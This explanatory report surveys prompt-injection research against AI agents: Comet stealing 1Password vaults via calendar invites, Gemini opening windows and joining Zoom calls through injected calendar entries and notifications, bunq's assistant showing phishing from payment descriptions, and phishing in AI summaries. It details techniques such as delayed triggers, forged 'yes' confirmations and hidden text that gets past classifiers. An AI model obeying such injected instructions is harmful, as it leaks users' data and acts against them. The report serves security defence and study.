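PromptArmor treated this as a risk of the design, which lets an agent act across many connected systems, and publicly warned users about it. It reported no fix. It had separately told Microsoft about a flaw that let data out of Cowork's sandbox directly. Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links but also stops staff from printing those files or opening them in Word or Excel. PromptArmor's other main advice is to reduce what each employee can open, since Cowork can read nearly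 all of it.

### Severity scores and real victims

The severity scores for these flaws are hard to compare. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and the database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft still labelled SearchLeak "critical" on its own separate scale. CoSnitch, which also needed one click, has a score of 8.8, according to the United Nations University.

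None of these attacks has a known victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone was exploiting SearchLeak when Varonis disclosed it. Varonis saw no sign that anyone was using CoSnitch, and Cato knows of no customer affected by ReLeak. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the hackers were Cato's researchers.

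Microsoft is better placed than its customers to know whether anyone used these flaws to steal data. In EchoLeak, the stolen data passed through Microsoft's own Teams servers, which may have kept a record of the request. Ravia does not say how Microsoft checked. Checking would be harder for CoSnitch, because Varonis found that the request carrying the stolen data looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page.

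## The Comet browser and the 1Password vault

To get data out of Copilot, researchers usually had to find a Microsoft server that would pass a request along. Getting data out of an AI browser is easier because it is built to open web addresses. Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity, is a browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click buttons, fill in forms and move between sites. In late 2025, the security company Zenity found that a calendar invitation could make Comet send files from the user's computer and passwords from 1Password, a password manager, to an attacker.

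### What the same-origin policy does not cover

Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to separate websites. An origin is roughly one website, and code from one origin cannot read pages from another. If Tomasz has his bank open in one tab and a dubious film site in another, the film site's code cannot read his balance. The browser's sandbox also stops web pages from accessing the files on his computer.

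These rules restrict the code in web pages, but Tomasz can still read his balance in one tab and type it into a form in another, and an agent in his browser can do the same. He has already logged in to his bank and his mail, so the agent can open both with his access. If the agent follows instructions on the film site to copy the balance into a form there, the same-origin policy doesn't block it, because the film site's code has not read the bank's page.

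Chrome's Site Isolation keeps pages from different sites in separate processes. Google acknowledges that a hijacked agent effectively bypasses this protection if nothing limits which sites it can use. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, traces the problem to the agents' job, which often requires them to work across sites.

Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* explains how the agent works. The model runs on Perplexity's servers and receives a simplified description of each page, with a reference number for every button, link and text box. The model replies with commands, such as to click an item or open an address. A browser extension (an add-on program) included with Comet carries out these commands, and its clicks look like a person's to websites.

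Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already demonstrated an attack on Comet in August 2025. It hid instructions in a Reddit post, and Comet's assistant followed them, fetched a one-time password from Gmail and disclosed it. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw and knew of no stolen data. Brave found that the attack still worked weeks later, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

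### An invitation to a job interview

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how an attacker could steal local files, and a companion report with the same title covers the password vault. The file attack went like this:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation to a job interview, with believable names and an agenda. Far below, after many blank lines, are instructions for the agent.
2. The victim asks Comet to accept the meeting. Few people would scroll down to the instructions, but the model receives the whole description.
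3. The hidden text claims that the usual button for accepting is broken and directs Comet to another page, which the attacker runs.
4. Comet opens that page in the background, while the victim still sees the calendar.
5. Comet follows the instructions there, finds the private data and opens an address on the attacker's server that contains it.

The vault attack began in the same way, but the invitation itself contained the full instructions, including a link that took Comet towards 1Password.

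The researchers had extracted the instructions that Perplexity gives its model. They copied the format so that part of the hidden text looked like a note from Comet's software and another part like a button. They wrote some of the text in Hebrew because they had found that another language helped it get past the safeguards. They also presented the theft as a story or a treasure hunt. Zenity Labs calls the result "intent collision", meaning the model merges the user's task and the attacker's into a single plan.

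The researchers refined the wording by testing it on two of their own Google accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim. A real attacker could do the same and then send the target only one invitation. Zenity Labs says such testing makes the attack reliable, but gives no success rate.

This was a zero-click attack, and other untrusted content could have carried the same instructions. Other researchers have used calendar invitations to attack Google's Gemini. Zenity's attack needed only text, but malicious extensions can also hijack AI browsers, as The Hacker News reports in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

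### From local files to the whole vault

Like other browsers, Comet can list the folders on a computer if the user enters a local file address. Its agent could open such addresses too. In the file attack, a button on the attacker's page led to one of them. Comet searched the folders, opened a file of dummy passwords and sent out the contents. In one run it displayed a warning only after it had sent the data, and when it worked in the background it gave no warning.

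1Password was a more valuable target. It keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault, and signing in on a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a code generated on the user's device. This protects well against a thief at another computer. But 1Password's browser extension fills in logins and, by default, signs the user in to the 1Password website whenever the extension is unlocked. In Zenity Labs' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours.

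Comet therefore needed neither the password nor the key. It opened the website, searched for a login, clicked to reveal its password, and sent the username and password to the attacker.

In a longer version of the attack, Comet opened the 1Password account settings and changed the password to one the attacker had chosen, while the extension filled in the old password. After a password change, 1Password offers the user an Emergency Kit, which contains the Secret Key. Comet sent the key and the account's email address to the attacker, who could then sign in from another computer and read everything in the vault.

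### What the vault attack required

*Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) gives 1Password's account of who may be affected. The user must have an agent that browses the web on its own and reads untrusted content while the 1Password extension is unlocked. The attack Zenity demonstrated also relied on automatic sign-in.

Two-factor authentication would have prevented the full takeover, because the attacker could not have logged in even with the new password and the Secret Key. Single sign-on, in which an employer's login system controls access, would have prevented the password change, which would have needed an administrator's approval. But neither would have stopped Comet from reading individual logins in a vault that was already open.

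Hall and Sen point out that the extension gives access to only one item at a time and cannot export a whole vault. This might slow the theft of individual passwords, but it does not help once an attacker has taken over the account. Neither 1Password nor Zenity mentions a real victim.

### Three ways to reach the same files

Zenity Labs reported the file attack to Perplexity on October 22, 2025, and the vault attack to both companies on November 3. On November 21, Bugcrowd, a service that handles reports of security flaws, rated the file attack P1, its most serious category. Perplexity said on December 4 that it was working on a fix, which it issued on January 23, 2026.

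The fix was a check in ordinary code. Before the extension carries out a command from the model, it rejects any address that leads to local files. Four days later, Zenity found that the check missed a variant of the address normally used to view a page's source code. Perplexity issued another patch on February 11, and Zenity confirmed on February 13 that it worked. The findings came out on March 3.

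Zenity later got past the block again by changing the end of the address. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* does not say when this happened or whether Perplexity has closed the bypass. The March report is right that the demonstrated attack "no longer works", but local files may still be reachable.

### Whose flaw was it?

1Password investigated the vault attack for three weeks and concluded that it was not a vulnerability in its product. In a public advisory on January 30, it called the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" from AI agents. Hall and Sen write that the attack does not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its security controls, and that the extension does only what a signed-in user could do. They do not name Comet or Perplexity. Zenity (2026) went further than the advisory and wrote in its press release that 1Password "confirmed that the root cause resides in Perplexity's browser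 execution model".

1Password is right that Comet obeyed the wrong person and that nobody broke the encryption, but 1Password had helped make the vault accessible to Comet. In September 2025 it announced that it was Perplexity's first security launch partner and offered Comet users "safer and effortless access" to their credentials. One of its principles for Comet was "Authorization must be deterministic, not probabilistic", which means that fixed rules should control access, not a model's judgement. 1Password applied this to filling in passwords, but automatic sign-in gave anything that controlled the browser a way into the vault itself.

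Automatic sign-in had already raised concerns unrelated to AI. In a separate advisory, 1Password describes a hypothetical attack on the feature by someone who had already compromised a marketing website, and says it has since improved the extension. 1Password's default settings greatly worsened the vault attack that Perplexity's agent made possible.

### The settings that users have to change

Perplexity blocked the agent from accessing local files for all users. It also improved its detection of hostile instructions and made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. But detection can miss instructions worded in new ways, and people who see many confirmation requests tend to approve them without reading them.

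The measures that would have stopped the vault attack outright were all optional when Zenity published:

- **Blocked sites in Comet.** Users can list sites where the agent may not act. If 1Password's site had been on the list, the vault attack would have failed regardless of what the invitation said.
- **Automatic sign-in to 1Password.** Users can now turn this off, and employers can manage it for their staff.
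- **Confirmation before filling in a login.** Users can make the extension ask first. The question appears in a window that the agent cannot see.

According to Zenity Labs, changing both 1Password settings would also have made the attack impossible. Users can also set the extension to lock sooner, which gives an attacker less time. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* warns that anyone who doesn't change the settings remains exposed.

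Perplexity could reasonably have blocked its agent from accessing password managers by default. Few people need an agent to browse their vault, because the extension can fill in a login without the agent's help. 1Password's system for Anthropic's Claude is stricter. The agent requests a login, the user approves it in a separate desktop app, and 1Password enters the password into the page without showing it to the model.

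### Seven AI browsers at the University of Washington

Comet is not the only browser whose agent can cross the boundaries between sites. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browser products at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They presented the paper at a workshop that April.

The researchers built harmless test websites on two domains and questioned each agent manually to find out what it could read from another site, whether it could act on a page, and what it remembered from one page to the next. They also asked each agent to follow a page's instructions, as a rough substitute for prompt injection. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, is listed twice in the results because its Agent Mode behaved differently.

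| Product | Read content embedded from another site | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
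| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

Many pages embed content from other sites, such as advertisements. If a mail site displays a hostile advertisement and the user asks the agent to summarise the page, instructions in the advertisement could make the agent type the summary, including private mail, into a form that submits itself to the advertiser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft on their test pages with Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack, but the researchers had no working injection for them.

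The restricted products also had weaknesses. Copilot in Edge couldn't read embedded content, but it was the only agent that freely read tabs from different sites. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude could also run its own code inside any page, which makes a successful injection especially dangerous.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection has some merit, since the study mostly examined what would happen after an injection succeeded. But such injections keep succeeding, and the study's main finding is that the protection the same-origin policy provides in these browsers depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

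Comet's result shows that a simple test proves little about a browser's security. Comet did not follow the page's instructions in this study, but the experiments took place before Perplexity introduced its measures against Zenity's vault attack on February 13. In June, the security company LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by disguising a request for private data as a game, according to Horne (2026) in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*. Most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

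The researchers called the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft thoughtful. Anthropic did not reply. The paper also lists Firefox and Perplexity as not replying, but according to the University of Washington's announcement, Perplexity declined. The project page lists Firefox as both declining and not replying, which must be a mistake.

The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now, though the project page only advises caution. Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted products, paid for part of the research. The security company Trail of Bits had independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft in unnamed products and urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

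### Inherent, or a design choice?

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in the March press release, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) later described the access that several AI browsers give their agents as "design choices, not vulnerabilities".

The later description fits the Comet case better. Nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from steering a model, so that weakness is inherent in current agents. But Perplexity chose to let the agent open local files, and the demonstrated attack stopped working when the company withdrew that permission. The change didn't prevent the agent from browsing the web or users from opening their own files.

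Blocking every route to the same harm is harder. Zenity got past Perplexity's file block twice. It also got Comet to use programs on the victim's computer that accept commands through a browser, which Zenity says gave the attacker full control of the machine. In another demonstration, Atlas could not press Amazon's final purchase button, so it prompted Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that this attack and one on Claude in Chrome remained unpatched.

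Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe that browser makers cannot solve the problem. It announced $125 million in new funding the same week it presented its full browser research. Its evidence is more encouraging than its slogan, because the blocks that failed covered only particular addresses or a single button. Blocking the whole 1Password site would have kept the agent out of the web vault by any route.

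A more general limit may also be practical. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, which enforces the same-origin policy on the agent in an open-source AI browser. SOPGuard reduced violations to zero on the researchers' own benchmark. It added 2 to 6% to running time and did not significantly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. An attacker who studied SOPGuard might still find a way around it, but the results suggest that an agent can be useful without being free to carry data between any two sites.

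## Google Gemini, phone notifications and the smart home

Gemini, Google's assistant, can read a user's mail and calendar and operate devices in the home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how the researchers used a calendar invitation to make Gemini open the windows of a flat, before Zenity used one to attack Comet. They reported the attack to Google in February 2025 and published it that August, after Google had added new defences. In the same month, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach reported a second attack to Google, which got past those defences through the notifications on an Android phone.

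### A calendar invitation that opened a window

Gemini divides its work among several agents. A main model plans the task and calls the others, such as one for the calendar, one for home devices and one, called Utilities, that opens apps and web addresses on Android phones. Only the main model can start another agent, and it receives only each agent's answer. This separation should limit the damage if one agent processes hostile content. But the calendar agent's answer includes event titles, which anyone who sends an invitation can write, so an attacker's text can still reach the main model.

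1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in the title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events, and the calendar agent passes the titles to the main model.
3. Gemini lists the events. The instructions tell it to wait until the user says a word such as "thanks".
4. The victim thanks Gemini, which calls the home agent and opens the window.

The researchers also turned on a boiler and the lights. On Android, they made Gemini open a website, which revealed the phone's rough location and started a download. They made it launch Zoom and stream video of the victim to the attacker's meeting. In other tests, Gemini deleted a calendar event and sent out the titles of six meetings inside a web address. The researchers ran all of these tests on their own accounts and in their own homes.

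A stranger's invitation does not always reach the calendar, because users can choose to see invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied by email. The known-senders setting does little against a jealous spouse or a former friend, who Nassi and colleagues think would be among the more likely attackers.

### Delayed activation

The wait for "thanks" was meant to get around one of Google's protections. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had found a gap in that protection in November 2023. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* explains that Gemini would not open a user's mail or documents in a turn (one request and its answer) in which it had read untrusted content. The protection ended with that turn, but the untrusted text stayed in the model's input for the rest of the conversation.

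Rehberger therefore wrote an email that told Gemini to wait for the user's next request before acting. Gemini summarised the email without doing anything unusual. When the user asked something else, it searched the user's files for a document about cats and printed its text in the chat. Rehberger calls this "delayed tool invocation".

Because the user says the word that triggers the action, a rule that checks only the current turn detects a genuine user request and no new outside text. Attackers can also choose a word that people already say to assistants. Rehberger reported the gap to Google at the time, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue, but the method still worked for the calendar attack more than a year later.

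### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk standard from the car industry. They scored each attack's impact by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy, and its likelihood by averaging six factors, including the equipment, skill and time the attacker needs.

The researchers rated four of the 14 scenarios critical: streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread from one user's mailbox to the next. Opening the windows was rated critical because someone could photograph the resident through them. The researchers rated the risk of burglary one level lower. They rated six more scenarios high or very high. The paper gives the share rated high or worse as 73%, but 10 out of 14 is 71%.

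The researchers did not build the worm, and they relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger for planting false information in Gemini's memory. A likelihood rating of "very likely" means that the attack is cheap and easy, and is only weak evidence of how often anyone will try it. The ratings are therefore reasonable for ranking the harms but poor for predicting how many people will suffer them.

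They also estimated that five defences combined would reduce every risk to medium or below. An attacker would then need a cluster of expensive processors and perhaps months of preparation. They did not test this estimate. Yair developed his next attack by trial and error on an ordinary phone, though Google had not announced the same five defences.

### What Google changed

In a statement that the paper reprints, Google said Gemini would ask for the user's approval more often before using Workspace data, moving between apps or controlling a device. It also said it had improved its detection of suspicious links and its classifier for hostile instructions, then rerun the researchers' attacks with many variations.

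The statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's released products. Google had described most of these layers in a June 2025 post, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*. Nassi and colleagues write that the layers in that post were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

### Messages from any app

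SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) is Yair's account of the second attack, published on June 3. On Android, Gemini's Utilities agent can read a user's notifications aloud, and Yair found that Gemini would follow instructions in them. The hostile text could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger or a text message, and the victim did not have to install anything. Gemini on iPhones and on the web cannot read notifications, so The Hacker News (2026) describes the attack as limited to Android.

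The victim only had to ask Gemini to read the notifications, and from then on the attacker could control what Gemini said. In one demonstration, Gemini falsely announced that Yair, who stood in for the victim's manager, had sent a WhatsApp message asking for research documents to be put in a particular online folder.

The attacker did not need to know the manager's name. Gemini had already loaded the genuine notifications when it reached the hostile text, so the attacker could include an instruction to use the name of the first real sender among them. An attacker could therefore send the same message to many phones, and each victim would hear a familiar name.

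### A "yes" to a question the user never heard

Opening a window was harder, because Gemini refused every time Yair tried delayed activation with "yes" or "thanks" as the trigger. But when the hostile text made Gemini ask openly whether to open the window, and the user said yes, the window opened. Yair concluded that Google's check probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether "yes" made sense as permission.

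The attacker therefore needed Gemini to ask for permission in a way that the check would recognise and the victim would not. Yair found two ways to do this and named the method "Fake Context Alignment":

- **A foreign language.** Gemini asked the real question in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A victim who spoke no Chinese would probably take the first part for a glitch and answer the second.
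- **A silent link.** Gemini's voice skips the text of clickable links. Yair put the real question in a link, so that it appeared on the screen while Gemini said aloud that there had been an error and asked if the user was still there.

The final version put the Chinese question inside the silent link. A driver would hear an ordinary English question and say yes.

The victim doesn't have to tap anything the attacker sent, but does have to ask Gemini for the notifications and then say yes. Gemini turns on the microphone whenever it asks a question, which makes that answer easy to get. The purpose of asking for confirmation is to make sure the user has understood the question, but Google's check could verify only that the question was in the conversation and that a "yes" followed.

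### What Gemini could then do

Yair used this method to regain control of the windows, boiler and lights, and could again open web addresses to locate the victim or start a download. SafeBreach's list of results does not include stealing emails through the browser, which had worked in the calendar study.

Joining a Zoom meeting took another step, because Gemini now checked web addresses against Google's Safe Browsing database and refused any it did not recognise. A domain that has hosted a harmless site for a while automatically gets a clean rating, so Yair used one and had it redirect to a Zoom meeting. Gemini followed the redirect without asking, and the phone joined the meeting with its camera on.

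Yair had set the test phone to resolve SafeBreach's own domain to a local server, and the redirect existed only on that server. The demonstration shows that Gemini would follow a redirect from a trusted domain, but not how long a real domain would keep its clean rating after it began sending visitors into Zoom calls.

Yair also got Gemini to save the victim's name as "Danny" in its long-term memory, and to schedule a task that would read out recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so the false name would also appear on the victim's computer or tablet. A wrong name is harmless, and SafeBreach did not demonstrate a saved memory causing damage later. The daily task seems more worrying, because Gemini would regularly read new messages, including any from the attacker.

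The calendar paper has a category for poisoned memory, although SafeBreach presents these lasting effects as something its previous research had not identified. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* records that Rehberger had also poisoned Gemini's memory before SafeBreach did. The new part was doing it from a notification, after Google had blocked the older method.

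### Google's fix

SafeBreach reported the attack on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the injected notifications and the delayed actions. Google made the change on its own servers, and the flaw has no CVE number. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims.

A classifier can miss hostile text worded in a new way, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. Gavish says Google tries to reduce that risk by generating variants of each new attack and retraining its classifiers on them. Attacks now succeed less often, according to Gavish, who gives no rate. SafeBreach mentions no change to how Gemini checks a "yes" or reads links aloud. If those weaknesses remain, a message that gets past the classifier could exploit them again.

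Users who do not want to depend on the classifier can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's settings, or withdraw the Google app's permission to read and control notifications. Either choice also means they can no longer have messages read aloud in the car.

### Why notifications are harder to control than email

Google runs Gmail and Google Calendar, so it can filter what arrives there and let users reject invitations from strangers. It has no such control over WhatsApp or Signal, where other companies decide who may contact whom. Messages from all these apps become notifications, which Gemini reads through the same tool. An attacker who fails in one app can therefore try another, though Yair exaggerates in calling the number of entry points "effectively infinite".

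Spoken notifications are also harder to check than email. Someone listening while driving can't look at the sender's address or reread the text, and hears the manager's real message and the attacker's invented one in the same voice. The model generates the sender's name along with the rest of the text. People also tend to trust a message from a colleague more than a calendar entry from an unfamiliar company.

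The victim in Yair's attack had to ask for the notifications, but some assistants process messages as soon as they arrive. Nassi and colleagues warned about such assistants in 2025 and gave Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications automatically, as an example, though they did not test it. On a phone that does this, hostile text would enter the model's input even if the owner never spoke to the assistant.

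### The stages of "promptware"

Nassi and colleagues call hostile text of this kind "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware. Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi, developed the idea in January 2026. They call their seven stages a "kill chain", a security term for the sequence of steps in an attack, which defenders study to find places where they could interrupt it. Their paper came out before SafeBreach's report, but the notification attack fits most of the stages:

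| Stage | Meaning | In the notification attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | Gemini reads the attacker's message |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | The unheard question gets a "yes" past Google's check |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for useful data and tools | Gemini finds the name of a real sender |
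| Persistence | The attack outlasts the conversation | Gemini saves a false memory or schedules a daily task |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders later | Not shown |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, devices or people | Gemini opens Zoom |
| Actions on objective | The attacker does the intended harm | The window opens or the camera streams |

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. A hostile invitation can stay in the calendar and take effect whenever the user asks about that week, but only if Gemini fetches it. Text in the assistant's memory enters every new conversation. A notification usually disappears once the user dismisses it, so an attacker who wants the attack to persist needs something like the saved memory or the daily task.

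The table makes the attack look more complete than it was. Yair demonstrated the Zoom call, the false memory and the daily task separately, and no demonstration included every stage listed.

### Where the comparison with malware is weak

Promptware depends on how a model responds, so the same message may work once and fail later, whereas ordinary malware normally does the same thing each time it runs on the same computer. SafeBreach gives no success rate for its attack.

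"Privilege escalation" is a particularly loose fit, since it conventionally means gaining rights that the intruder's account did not have. Gemini already had permission to open the windows, and Yair only had to get it to do so. The older idea of a confused deputy describes this better. Promptware also does its reconnaissance after entry, if at all, rather than beforehand as a conventional intruder would.

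Brodt and colleagues found only two cases among 36 in which an attacker kept remote control of a hijacked assistant by sending it new instructions through prompts alone. One was the Reprompt attack on Copilot. None of the 36 cases reached more than five stages of the researchers' attack model. They accept that attackers may skip or merge stages, and offer the model as an aid to thinking.

Google could also block Yair's messages for every user at once, whereas malware stays on a computer until someone removes it. But a better filter on incoming text would not by itself delete false memories that Gemini has already saved.

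The model is still useful for finding gaps in a product's defences. Brodt and colleagues found plenty of work on keeping hostile text out and on training models to refuse it, but only three kinds of defence against an attack spreading to other apps and devices, and none against reconnaissance. Google's classifier is designed to keep hostile text out, and it cannot undo an action Gemini has already taken, such as opening a window.

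## The bunq banking assistant and phishing inside the app

In one of Yair's demonstrations, Gemini only passed on an invented message from a colleague, but that can be enough for fraud. In April 2026, the security company Blue41 published a test in which a two-cent transfer made a banking app's assistant show a phishing message, which impersonates a trusted organisation to get someone's password or money.

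The bank was bunq, a digital bank in Amsterdam with more than 20 million customers. It launched its assistant, Finn, in December 2023 to replace the search function in its app. According to CX Today's *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant*, Finn runs on Anthropic's Claude models and passes each request to one of a few agents, which can use more specialised agents, such as one that analyses transactions. bunq (2025) said Finn handled around 97% of support activity, and that customers most often asked it how much they had spent on groceries that month. To answer questions like this, Finn has to read the customer's transactions, and other people write part of each one.

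### A transfer of two cents

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack that went like this:

1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and puts instructions for the assistant in the payment description.
2. The customer opens the app and asks a routine question, such as what the recent transactions are.
3. The software fetches the transactions and adds them to the model's input, including the attacker's description.
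4. The model follows the description. Its answer contains what looks like a request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity again.

This is indirect prompt injection through a field that anyone who pays the customer can fill in. The attacker needed an account to pay from and the customer's account number, but no malware and no access to the customer's phone or login.

Blue41's example was short enough to fit in a payment description. In the Hacker News discussion *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, where Vissers answered questions as tvissers (2026), a reader counted 132 characters in the example, within the 140-character limit for European transfers. The reader also sent the same text between two of their own accounts without trouble.

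bunq already had filters against hostile instructions. In Blue41's tests, a filter recognised a crude injection with high confidence, but had difficulty telling a more careful one from ordinary transaction data. The careful text contained none of the usual phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. It wasn't hidden from the customer either, but few people study the description of a two-cent payment.

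### What the test did not show

Nobody lost money in the demonstration, which ended when the message appeared. A real customer would still have had to believe the message and hand something over. Vissers and Van hamme do not report how often the attack worked, or whether Finn could have made a payment itself.

One Hacker News reader called the attack "a bit meh", because the victim had to receive money from a stranger, ask about that transaction and then click a link. Vissers agreed that it was "not a one-click account takeover", but pointed out that the victim could ask any question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions. He is right, and this matters because customers ask such questions all the time. Another reader objected that the bank could trace whoever sent the two cents. Tracing would deter some people, but fraudsters often use accounts in other people's names.

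bunq appears to have made no public statement about the test, so the only account comes from Blue41, which has since changed it. In a later version, Blue41 calls its client "a leading European bank" and gives the amount as €0.01 in a caption but still €0.02 in the text. By June 11, readers who followed the original link were landing on Blue41's home page. Removing the name is not a retraction, since the description of the attack is otherwise almost unchanged, but it leaves readers with no second source to check.

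### Why the assistant needs no power over money

Banks tell customers to open the app instead of trusting links in messages. In this attack, the false request appears inside the app, in the bank's own assistant.

The attacks on Copilot and Comet required the assistant to send data out, but here the customer would give it away by typing a password into a fake page or reading a code to someone on the phone. Removing the assistant's ability to make payments would therefore not prevent the fraud. Vissers and Van hamme likewise write that an assistant that can only read may still mislead people.

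The assistant can also make the phishing message personal. Suppose Jonas paid €340 for train tickets yesterday. The sender of an ordinary phishing text would have to guess what he had bought. An attacker who puts instructions in a payment description can have the model mention Jonas's largest recent payment and say that the bank will cancel his tickets unless he confirms his identity. The attacker never sees the payment and can send the same description to thousands of people. Yair used a similar technique when he had Gemini fill in the name of a real sender.

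It is unclear how much more believable this makes a message. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso, which tested a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot, was struck by "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant. That is a researcher's impression, not a measurement of how many people fell for it. Still, it seems likely to be right, because customers have been warned about emails for years and hardly at all about assistants. Dang's *Prompt Injection* warns readers of the German banking association's website that criminals can manipulate an AI's answers, but its example is an AI service summarising a website. A bank would find it more awkward to tell customers to distrust the assistant in its own app.

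In a case unrelated to Finn, the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, fined bunq €170,000 in June 2026 for responding too late to seven complaints from customers who were victims of online fraud. According to the AFM's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026), fraud by people posing as bank staff often begins with a phishing message, such as a text asking the customer to complete an identity check. The sums involved sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros. bunq argued that the customers had shared their login details and that a bank is not liable for such losses, but it eventually reimbursed each customer who had lost money for 80 to 100% of the loss. That argument would be much harder to make if bunq's own assistant had sent the request.

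### The false warning in Gemini's email summaries

This kind of attack predates Blue41's work. In July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a false security warning that a researcher had produced in Gmail. The researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI products.

The email looked harmless but contained hidden text, which was white or had a font size of zero. This text was written to look like an order from an administrator. When the recipient pressed the summarise button, Gemini ended its summary with a warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password, and gave a phone number to call. A fraudster answering that number could ask for the password.

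The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect. 0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk, but each victim had to ask for a summary and then act on it. The warning was more generic than the message in bunq's app, and would have been the same for every recipient.

Four weeks earlier, Google had described its defences for Gemini, which included removing suspicious web addresses and refusing to load external images, but neither measure blocks phone numbers. The classifiers that should have caught the hidden instructions were still being rolled out.

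Google told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence of attackers using this method and that it was constantly hardening its defences (Kovacs, *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). The statement did not mention a specific fix. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links.

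According to Google's current help page, Gemini may warn users about malicious content, leave it out of the answer or refuse to answer. This is sensible, but it puts real security warnings in the same place where the false one appeared. In the example Google published in 2025, the real warning was a yellow banner with a link to a help article, while the false one was a line of text in the summary. Users can tell the two apart only if they know that this difference matters.

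### From Gemini to other assistants

The same deception later worked in other products. In March 2026, Permiso reported that text in an email could make Microsoft Copilot add an "Action Required" section to its summary that looked like a notice from Microsoft. KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* (2026) notes that Copilot could also include internal information, which would make the notice more personal, as in the bunq attack. In May, Permiso described a ChatGPT version of the attack, which it called ChatGPhish. Hostile text in a web page could make the false message appear when a user asked for a summary, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026).

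By October, the security company Barracuda was describing phishing emails written for both a human reader and an AI assistant. Arntz (2026) explains in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that one email gave the human a locked attachment and its password, and gave the assistant hidden instructions for handling the message. Another told a summarising assistant to add the urgent task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who changed them would send the next payment to the attacker.

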